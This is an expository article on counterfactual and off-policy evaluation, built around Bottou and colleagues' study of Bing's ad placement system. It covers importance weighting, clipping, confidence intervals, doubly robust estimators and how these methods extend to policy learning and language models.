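# Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems: the Bottou et al. method and its uses in AI safety

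## The ad placement system and its causal model

Counterfactual reasoning about a computer system means estimating how the system would have performed if its designers had built it differently. It matters most for systems that learn from data and also act on people, because such a system's decisions affect the data it later learns from. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013) developed a method for this using the system that places ads on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, cited the paper, and researchers now make related estimates for language models.

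Léon Bottou and seven of his eight co-authors did the work at Microsoft; the eighth, Jonas Peters, was at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen. They submitted the first version to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in September 2012 and also issued it as a Microsoft technical report that year. The journal published the revised paper in November 2013.

### From query to revenue

When a user types a query, the placement engine finds the eligible ads, which are those whose advertisers asked to appear for such a query. It looks up each advertiser's bid, the most that advertiser will pay for a click. A statistical model then estimates the probability that the user will click on each ad in each position on the page. The bid times this probability is the ad's rank-score for that position, so a $2 bid on an ad with an estimated 5% chance of a click scores 10 cents. Each position also has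 a reserve, the minimum rank-score an ad needs to appear there. The engine picks the ads and positions that give the highest total score within these limits, and sets a price for a click on each ad. The result is the "ad slate". The user's clicks, if any, and the prices determine the revenue.

Some ad positions are worth far more than others. Users tend to notice ads in the mainline, and an ad that misses the mainline reserve may appear in the less attractive sidebar.

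The obvious way to test whether another input to the click model would improve the system is a controlled experiment. Engineers split the users at random, give one group the changed system, and compare the results. Kohavi (2013), in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, counted more than 250 experiments on a typical day, with almost every user in about 15 of them. Kohavi also reports that fewer than a third of ideas move the metric they were supposed to improve, and that the share was even lower at Bing.

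That failure rate wastes a lot of work, because every idea must be fully implemented before anyone can test it. Bottou and colleagues also say that an experiment on the ad engine typically takes a couple of months. Kohavi's example of a Bing experiment runs for two weeks, so ad experiments were probably among the slower ones. Traffic is limited too. Users are easy to split into groups, but advertisers are not, because several of them compete in every auction, and controlling for both at once is "probably impossible". Experiments can settle whether to ship a finished change, but they are a poor way to decide which changes to build. They are even less suited to training the click model, which requires comparing a great many small changes one after another.

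### Why the logs mislead

Bing already had records of past pages and clicks. Bottou and colleagues use a real design question to show what goes wrong with relying on these records. The question is whether the model should consider how attractive the top ad is when it estimates the click probability of the second mainline ad.

Bottou et al. took three consecutive hours of Bing pages from one slice of traffic and kept those with at least two mainline ads. They then sampled 2,000 pages where the existing model estimated the top ad's chance of a click at less than 15%, and 2,000 where it estimated 15% or more. The table shows how often users clicked on the *second* ad, first for all pages and then split by the model's estimate for that ad.

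| Model's estimate for the top ad | All pages | Second ad's estimate low | Second ad's estimate high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% (124 of 2,000) | 5.1% (92 of 1,823) | 18.1% (32 of 176) |
| High | 7.5% (149 of 2,000) | 4.8% (71 of 1,500) | 15.6% (78 of 500) |

Over all pages, the second ad is clicked more often under a strong top ad, but it is clicked less often when pages with strong and weak second ads are considered separately. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because strong second ads draw over three times as many clicks as weak ones and appear on a quarter of the pages with a strong top ad, compared with 9% of the pages with a weak one. The difference in the mix of pages raises the overall click rate under a strong top ad, regardless of the top ad's own effect.

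The mix most likely has a common cause, the user's intention. People who search in order to buy something click more on ads in every position, and the model, which takes the query as input, also produces higher estimates for every position. A variable that the analyst does not control and that distorts the apparent effect of something else is called a confounding variable.

The split figures are only weak evidence that a strong top ad takes clicks from its neighbour, for two reasons. First, the counts are small, and none of the three gaps is statistically significant on a standard test (z is about 1.6, 0.4 and 0.8, where the usual threshold is 2). The table still illustrates how the same log can support opposite conclusions. Second, even with more data, splitting by the second ad's estimate would remove the influence of intent only if that estimate tracks intent about as closely as the top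 ad's does, and only if no other causal path connects the two ads, which nobody can check from the log.

If the engineer is right that strong top ads take clicks from the ads below them, the new model would be more accurate and would lower its estimates for second ads on commercial pages. Some of those ads would then miss the reserve and drop into the sidebar, so the more accurate model would probably lose clicks and money. The engineer could lower the reserves to compensate, but couldn't predict the result from the log.

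Randomisation solves this problem, as a medical example shows. Bottou and colleagues retell the comparison of kidney stone treatments by Charig and colleagues (1986), in which a less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%, although surgery did better for both small and large stones. Doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones, who were more likely to recover with either treatment. An analyst who knows about stone size can compare the treatments separately for each size, but can't make the same correction for a cause that nobody has thought of. If a coin toss assigns the treatment, no trait of the patient, known or unknown, can influence the assignment.

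Software can produce the same illusion. Bottou's lecture slides *Learning to Interact* (2016) describe a program that sometimes highlights its suggestions in red. Users accept 15% of the red suggestions and 12% of the plain ones, but only because a bug shows red more often to people who already like suggestions. Both those people and the other users slightly dislike the red. More data of the same kind would make the wrong conclusion, that red helps, look more certain.

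### A chain of equations

To reason about changes to the ad system, Bottou and colleagues write it as a structural equation model, a list of equations that each compute an effect from its direct causes. They largely follow Judea Pearl's mathematical framework for causal reasoning.

| Equation | What it produces | Do the engineers know the function? |
|---|---|---|
| x = f₁(u, ε₁) | the query, from the user's intent u | No |
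| a = f₂(x, v, ε₂) | the eligible ads, from the query and the stock of ads v | Yes |
| b = f₃(x, v, ε₃) | the bids | Yes |
| q = f₄(x, a, ε₄) | the scores: click estimates and reserves | Yes |
| s = f₅(a, q, b, ε₅) | the ad slate | Yes |
| c = f₆(a, q, b, ε₆) | the click prices | Yes |
| y = f₇(s, u, ε₇) | the clicks, from the slate and the user's intent | No |
| z = f₈(y, c, ε₈) | the revenue | Yes |

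Each ε stands for an independent source of randomness. The engineers know six of the eight functions because they wrote them, but the other two describe how users behave and are not fully known. The quantities u and v come from outside the model.

The equation for clicks includes the slate and the user's intent but omits the scores and prices. Omitting them assumes that they have no direct effect on clicks, which is a safe assumption here because users never see them. A new scoring model can therefore change the clicks only by changing the slate.

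An intervention replaces one equation with another and leaves the rest unchanged. Examples include fixing a reserve at a constant and swapping the click model, which replaces f₄ with a new function. The change affects only downstream variables, following the chain from scores to slate to clicks to revenue. This requires that the chain have no loops, which is true for a single page because causes come before their effects.

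Much of the later literature uses a coarser vocabulary. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses an action in a given situation. For Bing, the situation is the user and the available ads, the action is the slate of ads with its prices, and the policy is all the code that turns the first into the second. The logging policy is the one that was running when the data were collected, and the target policy is the one whose performance the engineers want to know. Bottou and colleagues accept this translation but point out that treating the whole chain as a single choice of action discards the knowledge of which steps feed into which others.

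### The counterfactual question

An engineer wants to know how the system will perform if a new click model replaces the old one. Bottou and colleagues instead ask how the system would have performed if the new model had been in place during the weeks when the data were collected. This is a counterfactual question, and the existing data may be enough to answer it.

The word "counterfactual" also has a stricter use. In an example from a 2025 tutorial from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, a patient goes blind after a treatment, and the question is what would have happened to that same patient without it. An experiment alone can't answer this, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same person. Bottou and colleagues ask only about averages over many pages, which a randomised experiment can measure.

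Their question also assumes that the change happens "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". In reality, people who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore them, and advertisers adjust their bids when their results change. Ruling out these reactions is an instance of the isolation assumption, which states that the outcome of one trial, here one page, does not affect the others. In the model, this means drawing u and v afresh for every page from an unknown but fixed distribution.

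Statistical analysis requires an assumption that lets us treat the history of pages Bing has served as millions of comparable pieces. Without it, the whole history is a single data point, because each user's experience affects their next search. The assumption is false, strictly speaking, and Bottou and colleagues describe it as true "up to a point" and in need of constant scrutiny. For example, a publisher could easily raise revenue for a while in ways that annoy users and advertisers. So they recommend also measuring how relevant human judges find the ads and how much value advertisers get beyond what they pay.

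Including a false condition such as isolation does not make the question illogical, because the question is already about an imaginary past in which the new model was running. But an estimate made under isolation predicts the effects of a real launch only to the extent that users and advertisers keep behaving as they did before.

### Replay and reweighting

Bottou and colleagues describe two ways to answer counterfactual questions with existing data. Replay is the more familiar, though few people would think of it as counterfactual. To test a new image classifier, a researcher runs it on a collection of labelled images and averages the errors. That average estimates how the classifier would have performed if it had been in use when the images were collected. Replay works here because the researcher has both the classifier and the error measure, and because the content of an image does not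 depend on the classifier's output.

Replay requires knowing every function on every path from the point of change to the point of measurement. To test a new click model at Bing, engineers can rerun the auction and see exactly which slate of ads the page would have shown, but they can't replay the user's response because they don't know the function that produces it. They could simulate the user with a model of click probabilities, as Charles and Chickering (2012) did to evaluate auctions. Bottou and colleagues think this is unwise in some cases. For example, one setting they wanted to tune compensates for errors in the click model, so a simulation built on a click model is a poor way to measure how much compensation is needed.

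Reweighting can answer counterfactual questions without a model of how users behave. Suppose a trial assigns patients to treatments A and B by coin toss, and A succeeds in 80% of cases and B in 70%, so the trial as a whole succeeds in 75%. If nine patients in ten had received A, the success rate would have been 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70%, or 79%. We can calculate this without running another trial by giving more weight to outcomes that the other assignment rule would have produced more often, and less weight to the rest. This works because the coin toss ensures that the patients who got A resemble those who got B.

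The same method works on the ad system. Each logged page has an importance weight based on how much more or less likely its scores would have been under the new model. The weighted average of the clicks estimates how many clicks per page the new model would have received. The unknown user function is the same in the real and hypothetical systems, so it cancels out when the weights are computed, and the engineers need to know only the step they changed.

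Unlike replay, reweighting needs randomness in the logs. If the old system always gave the same scores to the same query and ads, the logs don't show how users respond to different scores, and no choice of weights can supply that information. The engineers therefore have to add randomness to the live system on purpose, before they know which questions they will want to ask. As Bottou says in his slides, they then have to collect the data only once, and can use it to test one idea after another offline.

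## Estimating an untried change from logged data

The average number of clicks per page under a target policy is a sum over every page that could occur, with each page's clicks multiplied by the page's probability under that policy. The engineers have no sample of such pages, because they never ran the policy. But they can multiply and divide each term by the page's probability under the logging policy, which leaves the sum unchanged:

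Y* = Σ y × P*(page) = Σ y × [P*(page) / P(page)] × P(page)

Here Y* is the average they want, y is the number of clicks on a page, P is a probability under the logging policy and P* is one under the target policy. The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight, w. The right-hand side is now an average under the logging policy, and the logs are a sample from that policy. So the engineers can estimate Y* from n logged pages by multiplying each page's clicks by its weight and averaging:

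Y* ≈ (1/n) × Σ wᵢyᵢ

In the causal model, the probability of a page is a product with one factor for each equation. A new scoring model changes only the factor for the scores q, given the query x and the eligible ads a, so all the other factors cancel, including the unknown one for clicks:

w = P*(q | x, a) / P(q | x, a)

In an example from Bottou's slides, the logging policy chose an action with probability 47% and the target policy would have chosen it with probability 35%, so the action's outcome gets a weight of 35/47, or about 0.74. To compute this weight later, the engineers need a record of the decision and everything its probability depended on. Bottou warns against logging outcomes instead of decisions.

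The formula also shows why the method needs randomness. If the target policy would use scores that the logging policy never produces, the weight has a zero denominator, and the log contains no pages to apply it to.

Statisticians call this technique importance sampling, and it is much older than the Bing work. Bottou and colleagues note its wide use for covariate shift, where the inputs to a model change but the relation between input and outcome does not. They say their method is closely related to the Monte Carlo methods in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, and to work by Lihong Li and co-authors in 2010 and 2011 on testing news recommendation policies offline. They mainly add a way to handle continuous quantities such as scores, with confidence intervals that remain meaningful when the logs cover some possibilities badly.

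### A worked example

Suppose an engine randomly chooses a high or a low reserve for each page, and uses the high one 80% of the time. The engineers want to know how many clicks they would have had if it had used the low reserve 60% of the time.

| Reserve | Pages | Clicks | Logging probability | Target probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Low | 200 | 16 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

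The estimate is (40 × 0.5 + 16 × 3) / 1,000, or 0.068 clicks a page, compared with the 0.056 the engine actually received.

The 95% margin of error on this estimate is about ±0.024, while running the target policy on 1,000 pages would have given about ±0.016. For this question, the log therefore gives as much precision as a direct test on roughly 420 pages. Most of the loss of precision comes from the 16 clicks with a weight of 3.

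The loss becomes severe with less exploration. If the engine had used the low reserve on only 2 pages in 1,000, each of those pages would have a weight of 300, and one click on either would add 0.3 to the estimate. Usually there would be no such click, and the estimate would be far too low. With continuous quantities the variance can be infinite, and then the usual confidence interval formula does not apply.

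### Clipping and the two intervals

Bottou and colleagues set very large weights to zero, which is called clipping. This makes the estimate more stable but biases it downwards, because it throws away clicks that the target policy would have received. They then work out how large the bias could be.

A clipping limit of 2 is too strict for this example, where a weight of 3 does little harm, but it makes the calculation easy to follow. It removes all 200 low-reserve pages from the estimate, which falls to 40 × 0.5 / 1,000, or 0.02. The mean weight falls from 1 to 800 × 0.5 / 1,000, or 0.4. The difference of 0.6 is the share of the target policy's pages about which the clipped data contain no information.

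If a page can receive at most one click, those missing pages contribute somewhere between 0 and 0.6 clicks per page to the average. Before sampling error, then, the truth lies between 0.02 and 0.62. In general, if M is the largest possible outcome and outcomes can't be negative, the truth lies between the clipped average and

clipped average + M × (1 − mean clipped weight)

This range, plus an allowance for error in estimating the mean weight, is the inner confidence interval. The outer confidence interval covers the sampling error in the clipped average. In the example, the normal approximation gives a 95% outer interval of about 0.014 to 0.026. Bottou and colleagues also give a more conservative formula, based on a 2009 theorem by Maurer and Pontil, which holds for any distribution of outcomes within the stated limits. It would widen the margin from about 0.006 to about 0.03. Part of that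 margin grows in proportion to the clipping limit, which is one reason to keep the limit low.

If the outer interval is wide, the engineers can keep the experiment as it is and collect more data. A hundred times as many pages would make that interval about a tenth as wide, but the inner interval would still have a gap of 0.6. If the inner interval is wide, the engineers should change the experiment so that it tries the neglected options more often.

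A higher limit shrinks the gap but increases the sampling error. In theory the engineers should choose the limit before they see the data, but Bottou and colleagues set it at the fifth largest weight in the data and report very consistent results.

Capping is a milder treatment that reduces large weights to the limit instead of removing them. Capping the example's weights at 2 gives an estimate of 0.052, a mean weight of 0.8 and a range of 0.052 to 0.252. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018), Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues found little difference between clipping and capping on data from the advertising company Criteo.

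They also found that the worst-case range can be too wide to be useful. A product recommender chooses among a huge number of possible rankings, so its weights vary wildly. To detect a 1% improvement in one real test, they needed a cap on the weights below about 100 to limit the variance, but above 10²³ to limit the possible bias. The bias is small only if the new policy does badly on the choices it makes much more often than the old one, but engineers usually propose a new policy because they expect those choices to do well.

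Capping the weights helps only when the error comes from a few extreme ones. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested capping on simulated data. When the logging policy gave every option at least a 2% chance, no weight could exceed 50, so a cap of 50 had no effect. The remaining error came from many moderately large weights. Capping did help when the minimum chance was lower.

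### Dividing by the sum of the weights

A common alternative divides the weighted clicks by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of pages. Without clipping, the estimate in the example stays the same, because the weights add up to 1,000, which is also the number of pages. After clipping, they add up to 400, and the estimate becomes 20/400, or 0.05.

That figure is the click rate of the high-reserve pages. The division relies on the unstated assumption that the missing 60% of pages would have performed like the pages that remain. In the example they wouldn't have, since low-reserve pages had a click rate of 8%. Bottou and colleagues criticise the practice because it gives wrong answers when the logs cover some possibilities poorly.

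As a single guess, 0.05 is still closer than 0.02 to the unclipped estimate of 0.068. Gilotte and colleagues treat the division as a crude model of the bias and build finer models on the same idea, because the worst-case range did not help them. If an engineer reports 0.05 alone, readers can't tell that most of the relevant evidence is missing. Reporting the mean clipped weight of 0.4 next to it avoids this problem.

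### The test on Bing

Bottou and colleagues tried the method on Bing's mainline reserves, the minimum scores for the prominent ad positions. For each page in the main experimental group, the engine multiplied these reserves by a random number from a log-normal distribution with mean 1 and σ = 0.3. About 95% of the multipliers fell between 0.52 and 1.74. The group contained 22 million result pages from five consecutive weeks.

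They used this one set of logs to estimate what would have happened if all the mainline reserves had been a given percentage higher or lower, with the same amount of noise. Each page's weight is the probability density of its multiplier under the shifted distribution, divided by its density under the original one. If the reserves are cut by 18%, a page that drew a multiplier of 0.7 gets a weight of about 1.6, and a page that drew 1.3 gets about 0.4.

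Bottou et al. checked the predictions against a second group of the same size, for which Bing actually reduced the mainline reserves by about 18% during the same weeks. The estimates of mainline ads, clicks and revenue per page matched the measurements "with high accuracy". The comparison is shown in a chart, without figures for the remaining error. The revenue estimates were less precise than the others because a few very competitive queries command high prices. For all three measures, the inner interval widened sharply once the hypothetical reserves were outside the range explored in the experiment.

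The noise caused a small but statistically significant increase in the number of mainline ads per page, relative to a control group without any randomisation. The differences in clicks and revenue were not significant, so any loss was too small to detect with this much traffic.

The match is good evidence that the weights were right and that the logs contained the necessary information. But it is one check of one change, and an 18% cut is well inside the explored range. The check also couldn't have detected users or advertisers adapting. Bing assigned pages to the groups regardless of who was searching, so the same person could see pages from both, and any change in that person's habits would have affected both groups. Bottou and colleagues chose this design to match the isolation assumption.

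A later Bing team was less satisfied with reweighting because engineers constantly update other parts of the ad system (Bayir, Xu and colleagues, *Genie*, 2018). If an update changes the inputs to the setting under study halfway through an experiment, the older data no longer represent the current system, and the engineers may have to start collecting again. The team's program, Genie, reruns old auctions through the current code and predicts the clicks with a statistical model. They report that it made better predictions than reweighting on traffic with frequent updates, and that Bing Ads used it for more than 10,000 jobs a year. However, it depends on the kind of click model that Bottou and colleagues wanted to avoid, and Bayir and colleagues acknowledge that it has trouble with changes far from existing practice. An engineer choosing between the two methods has to decide whether system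 updates or click-model errors are the greater risk.

Engineers can use the 22 million pages from the reserve test to estimate what would have happened if reserves had depended on the query, with different reserves for "car insurance" and "common cause principle". They can also estimate how much noise a future experiment could add without hurting results too much, and what the result would be with no noise at all. If the effect of the noise is roughly proportional to its variance, doubling the variance doubles the effect, so the engineers can estimate the result at one variance and at twice that variance, then subtract the second estimate from twice the first. Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, applied this general approach to a component of a commercial search engine and reported "very promising results".

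### Weighting by the ads shown

The weights in the Bing test depend on the multiplier, which users never see. Suppose that on one page any multiplier between 0.6 and 1.5 would have produced the same ads. Draws of 0.7 and 1.3 would then look the same to the user, but for an 18% cut the method weights one four times as heavily as the other, which only adds noise to the estimate.

Bottou and colleagues remove it by basing each page's weight on the probability of the ads shown. They rerun the auction to find the range of multipliers that would have produced the same ad slate, then divide the probability of that range under the target policy by its probability under the logging policy. A range of 0.6 to 1.5 has a probability of about 80% under the target policy and 87% under the logging policy, so both pages get a weight of about 0.91.

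With the same Bing data, weighting on the ad slate narrowed the inner intervals and considerably extended the range of reserves for which the estimates were accurate. This approach works only if every causal path from the untried change to the measurement passes through the variable used for the weights, and if the engineers know every step from the change to that variable. The slate meets the first condition for clicks but not for revenue, because the scores also affect the prices. Bottou and colleagues got good revenue estimates by weighting on the slate together with the prices of the ads that users clicked.

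### Adding a predictor

Reweighting alone doesn't use anything the engineers could have predicted about a page in advance, such as how clicks vary with the season whatever the reserve. Bottou and colleagues therefore subtract a prediction from each outcome, reweight only the error, and add the average prediction back. Their predictor uses only information that the change can't affect, such as the query or the date. Subtracting the prediction helps most when comparing two possible changes, because seasonal swings affect both in similar ways. Even subtracting a constant can make the comparison much more precise.

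Bottou et al. credit earlier statistical work by James Robins and co-authors, and say the technique is the same as the one in Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2012), *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*. It is usually called the doubly robust estimator. Dudík, Langford and Li had already applied it to logged decisions in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), using a form that they trace to Cassel and colleagues (1976). Their predictor also takes account of the action, so it can give different predictions for a high and a low reserve price.

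In the worked example, suppose a model predicts click rates of 4% with the high reserve and 9% with the low one, while the logged rates are 5% and 8%. Its prediction for the target policy is 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 9%, or 0.070. On the logged pages, it predicts 8 clicks too few with the high reserve and 2 too many with the low one. Weighting these errors by 0.5 and 3 gives a correction of (8 × 0.5 − 2 × 3) / 1,000, or −0.002, which brings the estimate back to 0.068.

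The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is unbiased if either the predictor or the logging probabilities are right. When both are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. Suppose the true click rate is 8%, the predictor is off by one percentage point, and the recorded probabilities are off by a tenth. The bias would be 1 percentage point with the predictor alone, 0.8 points with reweighting alone, and 0.1 points with the two combined. Bing's engineers chose the probabilities themselves, so the benefit of adding a predictor is greater precision.

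How much the doubly robust estimator improves on plain reweighting depends on how predictable the outcomes are. Dudík and colleagues tested it on nine classification datasets with known answers, revealing the result of only one randomly chosen label for each example. Over 500 repetitions, the predictor alone was clearly biased, while plain reweighting and the doubly robust estimator were not. The doubly robust estimator had smaller errors than plain reweighting. Gilotte and colleagues found that when only about one display in a thousand gets a click, even a good model of the click rate hardly predicts which one it will be, so the doubly robust estimator does little better than plain reweighting. In the worked example, the predictor reduces the sampling variance by only about 5%.

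Using the predictor without reweighting gives much narrower intervals, but they can exclude the true value. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) compared the methods on about 10,000 displays from the fashion shop ZOZOTOWN, where the true click rate of the target policy was 0.420%. The predictor's 95% interval ran from 0.438% to 0.474% and so excluded the true rate. The intervals from reweighting and from the doubly robust estimator included it, but they were about 0.8 percentage points wide, nearly twice the click rate. Intervals that wide reflect the uncertainty but don't help much in choosing between policies.

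A predictor doesn't make up for missing exploration either. If the engineers clip the worked example at 2 and use the same model, the correction comes only from the high-reserve pages and the estimate is 0.074. The low-reserve part of this estimate is only the model's prediction, even though 0.074 looks far better than 0.02. Without further assumptions about the model's error, the true value could still be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.62.

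## Choosing new policies from logs, from advertising to language models

One log is enough to estimate the results of thousands of possible policies, so a computer can search for the policy with the highest estimate. But this search favours policies that the log has little data on.

Suppose an engine serves 2,000 pages and users click on 5% of them whatever the setting. The engine uses its usual setting on 1,000 pages and spreads the rest evenly over 100 alternatives, so each alternative gets 10 pages. The estimate for the usual setting will be 0.05 clicks a page, give or take 0.014. For a policy that always uses one of the alternatives, that alternative's 10 pages each have a weight of 200, and every click adds 0.1 to the estimate. Most alternatives get no clicks and have an estimate of zero. But there is about a two in three chance that at least one gets three or more clicks, and the search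 then picks an alternative with an estimate of 0.3 or higher. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of 100 noisy estimates is usually much too high.

### Choosing by the lower bound

Bottou and colleagues maximise the clipped estimate instead. If θ stands for the adjustable settings and w̄ᵢ(θ) for the clipped weight of page i under those settings, they choose the θ that maximises

(1/n) × Σ w̄ᵢ(θ) yᵢ

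Apart from sampling error, this average is the lower bound described earlier. With a clipping limit of 20, every alternative in the example scores zero and the usual setting keeps its 0.05. The rule would reject even an alternative that was twice as good as the usual setting. But that alternative's range extends up to one click per page, so it is worth exploring next.

Some well-known learning algorithms do the opposite and pick the option with the highest upper bound. This suits a system that explores as it goes, because trying an overrated option soon corrects the estimate. When a policy is chosen from logs, the exploration is already over, and the chosen policy goes into the live system.

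The bound also has to hold for all the candidates at once. A 95% interval fails one time in 20 for a candidate chosen in advance. Among 100 candidates, about five intervals will fail, and the search tends to pick those whose lower bounds are too high. The simplest correction adds up the chances of failure. If each interval fails with probability δ, the chance that any of K intervals fails is at most K × δ. To be 95% sure of all 100, the engineers need 99.95% confidence in each. With a typical formula, that makes the main part of the margin about 1.5 times as wide. If the settings are continuous, there are infinitely many candidates, so Bottou and colleagues replace K with a measure of how flexible the family of policies is.

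They applied the rule to the "squashing exponent", the setting mentioned earlier that compensates for errors in the click model. The engine raises each estimated click probability to this power, α, before multiplying by the bid. Take a $1 bid with an estimated 10% chance of a click and a $2 bid with 4%. With α = 1, the scores are 0.10 and 0.08, and the first ad wins. With α = 0.5, they are about 0.32 and 0.40, and the second wins, because the engine relies less on its estimates and more on the bids. Lowering α raises all the scores, so the reserves have to change too.

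Bing randomised both the exponent and the mainline reserves on 12 million result pages over four consecutive weeks. The log let Bottou and colleagues choose a separate exponent and reserve multiplier for each cluster of similar queries. They maximised the estimated value of clicks to advertisers, because maximising revenue could simply have raised prices, and they limited the average number of mainline ads to protect users. Their chart for one cluster shows estimated values per page from 164 to 169 in arbitrary units. They did not report a live test of the tuned settings.

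### Adding a penalty for noise

Two policies can have the same clipped average even though one of them rests on far noisier data. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, penalise the noise directly. They score outcomes as losses from −1 (best) to 0 (worst), cap the weights at a limit c, and choose the policy that minimises

(1/n) × Σ uᵢ + λ × √(Var(u) / n), where uᵢ = lossᵢ × min(c, wᵢ)

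The second term is the standard error of the first, and λ sets how much it counts. The penalty comes from a guarantee which, with probability at least 1 − γ, holds for every policy in the family at once:

true loss ≤ (1/n) × Σ uᵢ + √(18 × Var(u) × Q / n) + 15 × c × Q / (n − 1)

Q grows with the logarithm of the family's flexibility and with the confidence required.

The scale of the losses matters more than in ordinary machine learning. If losses were positive, a policy that avoided every logged action would give each one a weight of zero, so its total loss would be zero, the best possible score. If losses are zero or negative, the same policy gets the worst score.

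Swaminathan and Joachims tested their algorithm, POEM, on four datasets with known correct labels. They hid the labels and logged only how many mistakes a weak model made on each attempt. On the dataset where the penalty helped most, which had 22 possible labels, the logging model averaged 3.45 mistakes per example. Training on the log reduced this to 2.81 without the penalty and 2.20 with it, while a model trained on the correct labels averaged 1.19. On another dataset the penalty made almost no difference (0.921 against 0.918). When they made the logging model nearly deterministic, POEM only reproduced that model's top choices, neither improving nor worsening the results.

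### A check on real advertising logs

Those tests used simulated logs, but Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues released 103 million real ad impressions from Criteo with their 2016 paper, *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*. Each impression was a banner showing one to six products. Criteo's system had chosen the products at random, with unequal probabilities, and had recorded those probabilities.

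They first checked whether the weights averaged 1, as they should for any target policy. This check doesn't require knowing the true click rate. For a policy that picks products uniformly at random, the average was 0.98 on one-product banners but only 0.51 on six-product banners (99% interval about 0.44 to 0.57). The interval was far too narrow because it relied on a normal approximation, which fails when much of the true average comes from a few enormous weights that are missing from the sample. With about 60 candidate products, there are some 36 billion ways to fill six slots in order, and Criteo had shown only about 130 million six-product banners.

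Lefortier and colleagues therefore compared learning methods only on one-product banners. They estimated the click rates from part of the log held out of training.

| Policy | Clicks per 10,000 banners | 99% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random choice | 44.7 | ±2.1 |
| Trained to predict clicks | 48.4 | ±3.3 |
| Logging policy | 53.5 | ±0.2 |
| Trained by reweighting | 54.1 | ±2.5 |
| Trained with the doubly robust estimator | 57.4 | ±14.0 |
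| POEM | 58.0 | ±3.4 |

POEM is the only method whose interval lies entirely above the logging policy's, with an estimated gain of about 8%. The policy trained to predict clicks did worse than the logging policy. These results support learning from the recorded probabilities when there are few options, though nobody in this comparison ran the new policies on live traffic.

### Guarantees for sequences of actions

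A six-product banner is a short sequence of choices. Other systems act several times in a row, such as a website that shows a visitor one ad after another. The weight of a whole sequence is the product of the weights of its steps:

w = [P*(a₁ | s₁) / P(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [P*(a_T | s_T) / P(a_T | s_T)]

Here aₜ is the action at step t, and sₜ is the situation in which the system takes it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, give a lower bound for this case. They scale each sequence's total reward to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by the weight, and reduce any result above a limit c to c. If Ȳ is the average of the n results and s their standard deviation, then with probability at least 1 − δ

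value of the target policy ≥ Ȳ − s × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Lowering large results to c can only reduce the average, so the lower bound is valid for any c fixed in advance. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to calculate the bound. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) points out that the same step can't simply be used to get an upper bound.

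They tested it on a standard 20-step control problem with 100,000 logged sequences. A weighted reward could have been as large as about 2.5 billion, though the largest one observed was 316. A classical bound that depends on the theoretical maximum was −5,831,000, which is useless for a quantity that can't be negative. The new bound was 0.154, and the plain estimate was 0.191. In an advertising simulator fitted to a large company's visitor data, the method needed 2 million sequences to show with 95% confidence that a new policy was better than the old one.

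*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by the same three authors, turned the bound into a learning algorithm. The user picks a minimum performance, and the algorithm returns a policy below it with probability at most δ. Repeating the procedure weakens this guarantee. The paper originally gave the chance of an error over k rounds as at most 2δ, but Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*.

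Strict bounds of this kind are usually too pessimistic for practical use, according to *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), so researchers use normal approximations instead. Such an approximation can fail badly, as the six-product banners show.

### Why language models are harder

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a new model makes each token in a 200-token response 5% more likely than the old model does, the response has a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it makes each token 5% less likely, the weight is about 1/28,000.

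The differences can cause trouble even when some ratios are above 1 and others are below it. Suppose each token's ratio is independently equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. The weights still average 1, but the average squared weight for a 200-token response is 1.04²⁰⁰, or about 2,550. A million logged responses would then have an effective sample size of about 400, meaning they would be worth roughly as much as 400 responses from the new model.

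Large action sets cause difficulties even when each decision has only one step, because the log contains fewer examples of each action. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a recommender with 10,000 items and a target policy that chose among the 10 best. Logging that concentrated on the 10 items with the highest rough estimates was as accurate with 1,000 observations as uniform logging was with 100,000. But this depends on having a good idea, before collecting the data, of what the target policy will choose. Large action sets also make it harder to find a good policy. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, found that training objectives designed to be easy to optimise beat more sophisticated estimators on datasets with up to a million actions.

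Reweighting also fails when the log omits the reasons for a choice. Bing's engineers set the probabilities, but users of language models often choose the model themselves. A user who likes short answers may pick a model known for them and also rate its answers highly. If the log doesn't record that preference, the preference distorts the ratings, just as users' intentions distorted the click rates at Bing.

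### Running the new model on old prompts

Engineers can run a new language model on stored prompts and see what it writes, which helps with all of these problems. In the terms used for Bing, they can replay the system up to its output. They still don't know how people would have judged that output, and recent methods differ mainly in how they supply these missing judgments.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fill this gap with a second language model as a cheap judge. They obtain more expensive, trusted scores for a small sample of responses and use them to learn how to convert the judge's scores to the trusted scale. They then average the converted scores of the new model's responses, without using importance weights. This resembles the click-model simulation that Bottou and colleagues distrusted, but adds a sample for checking it.

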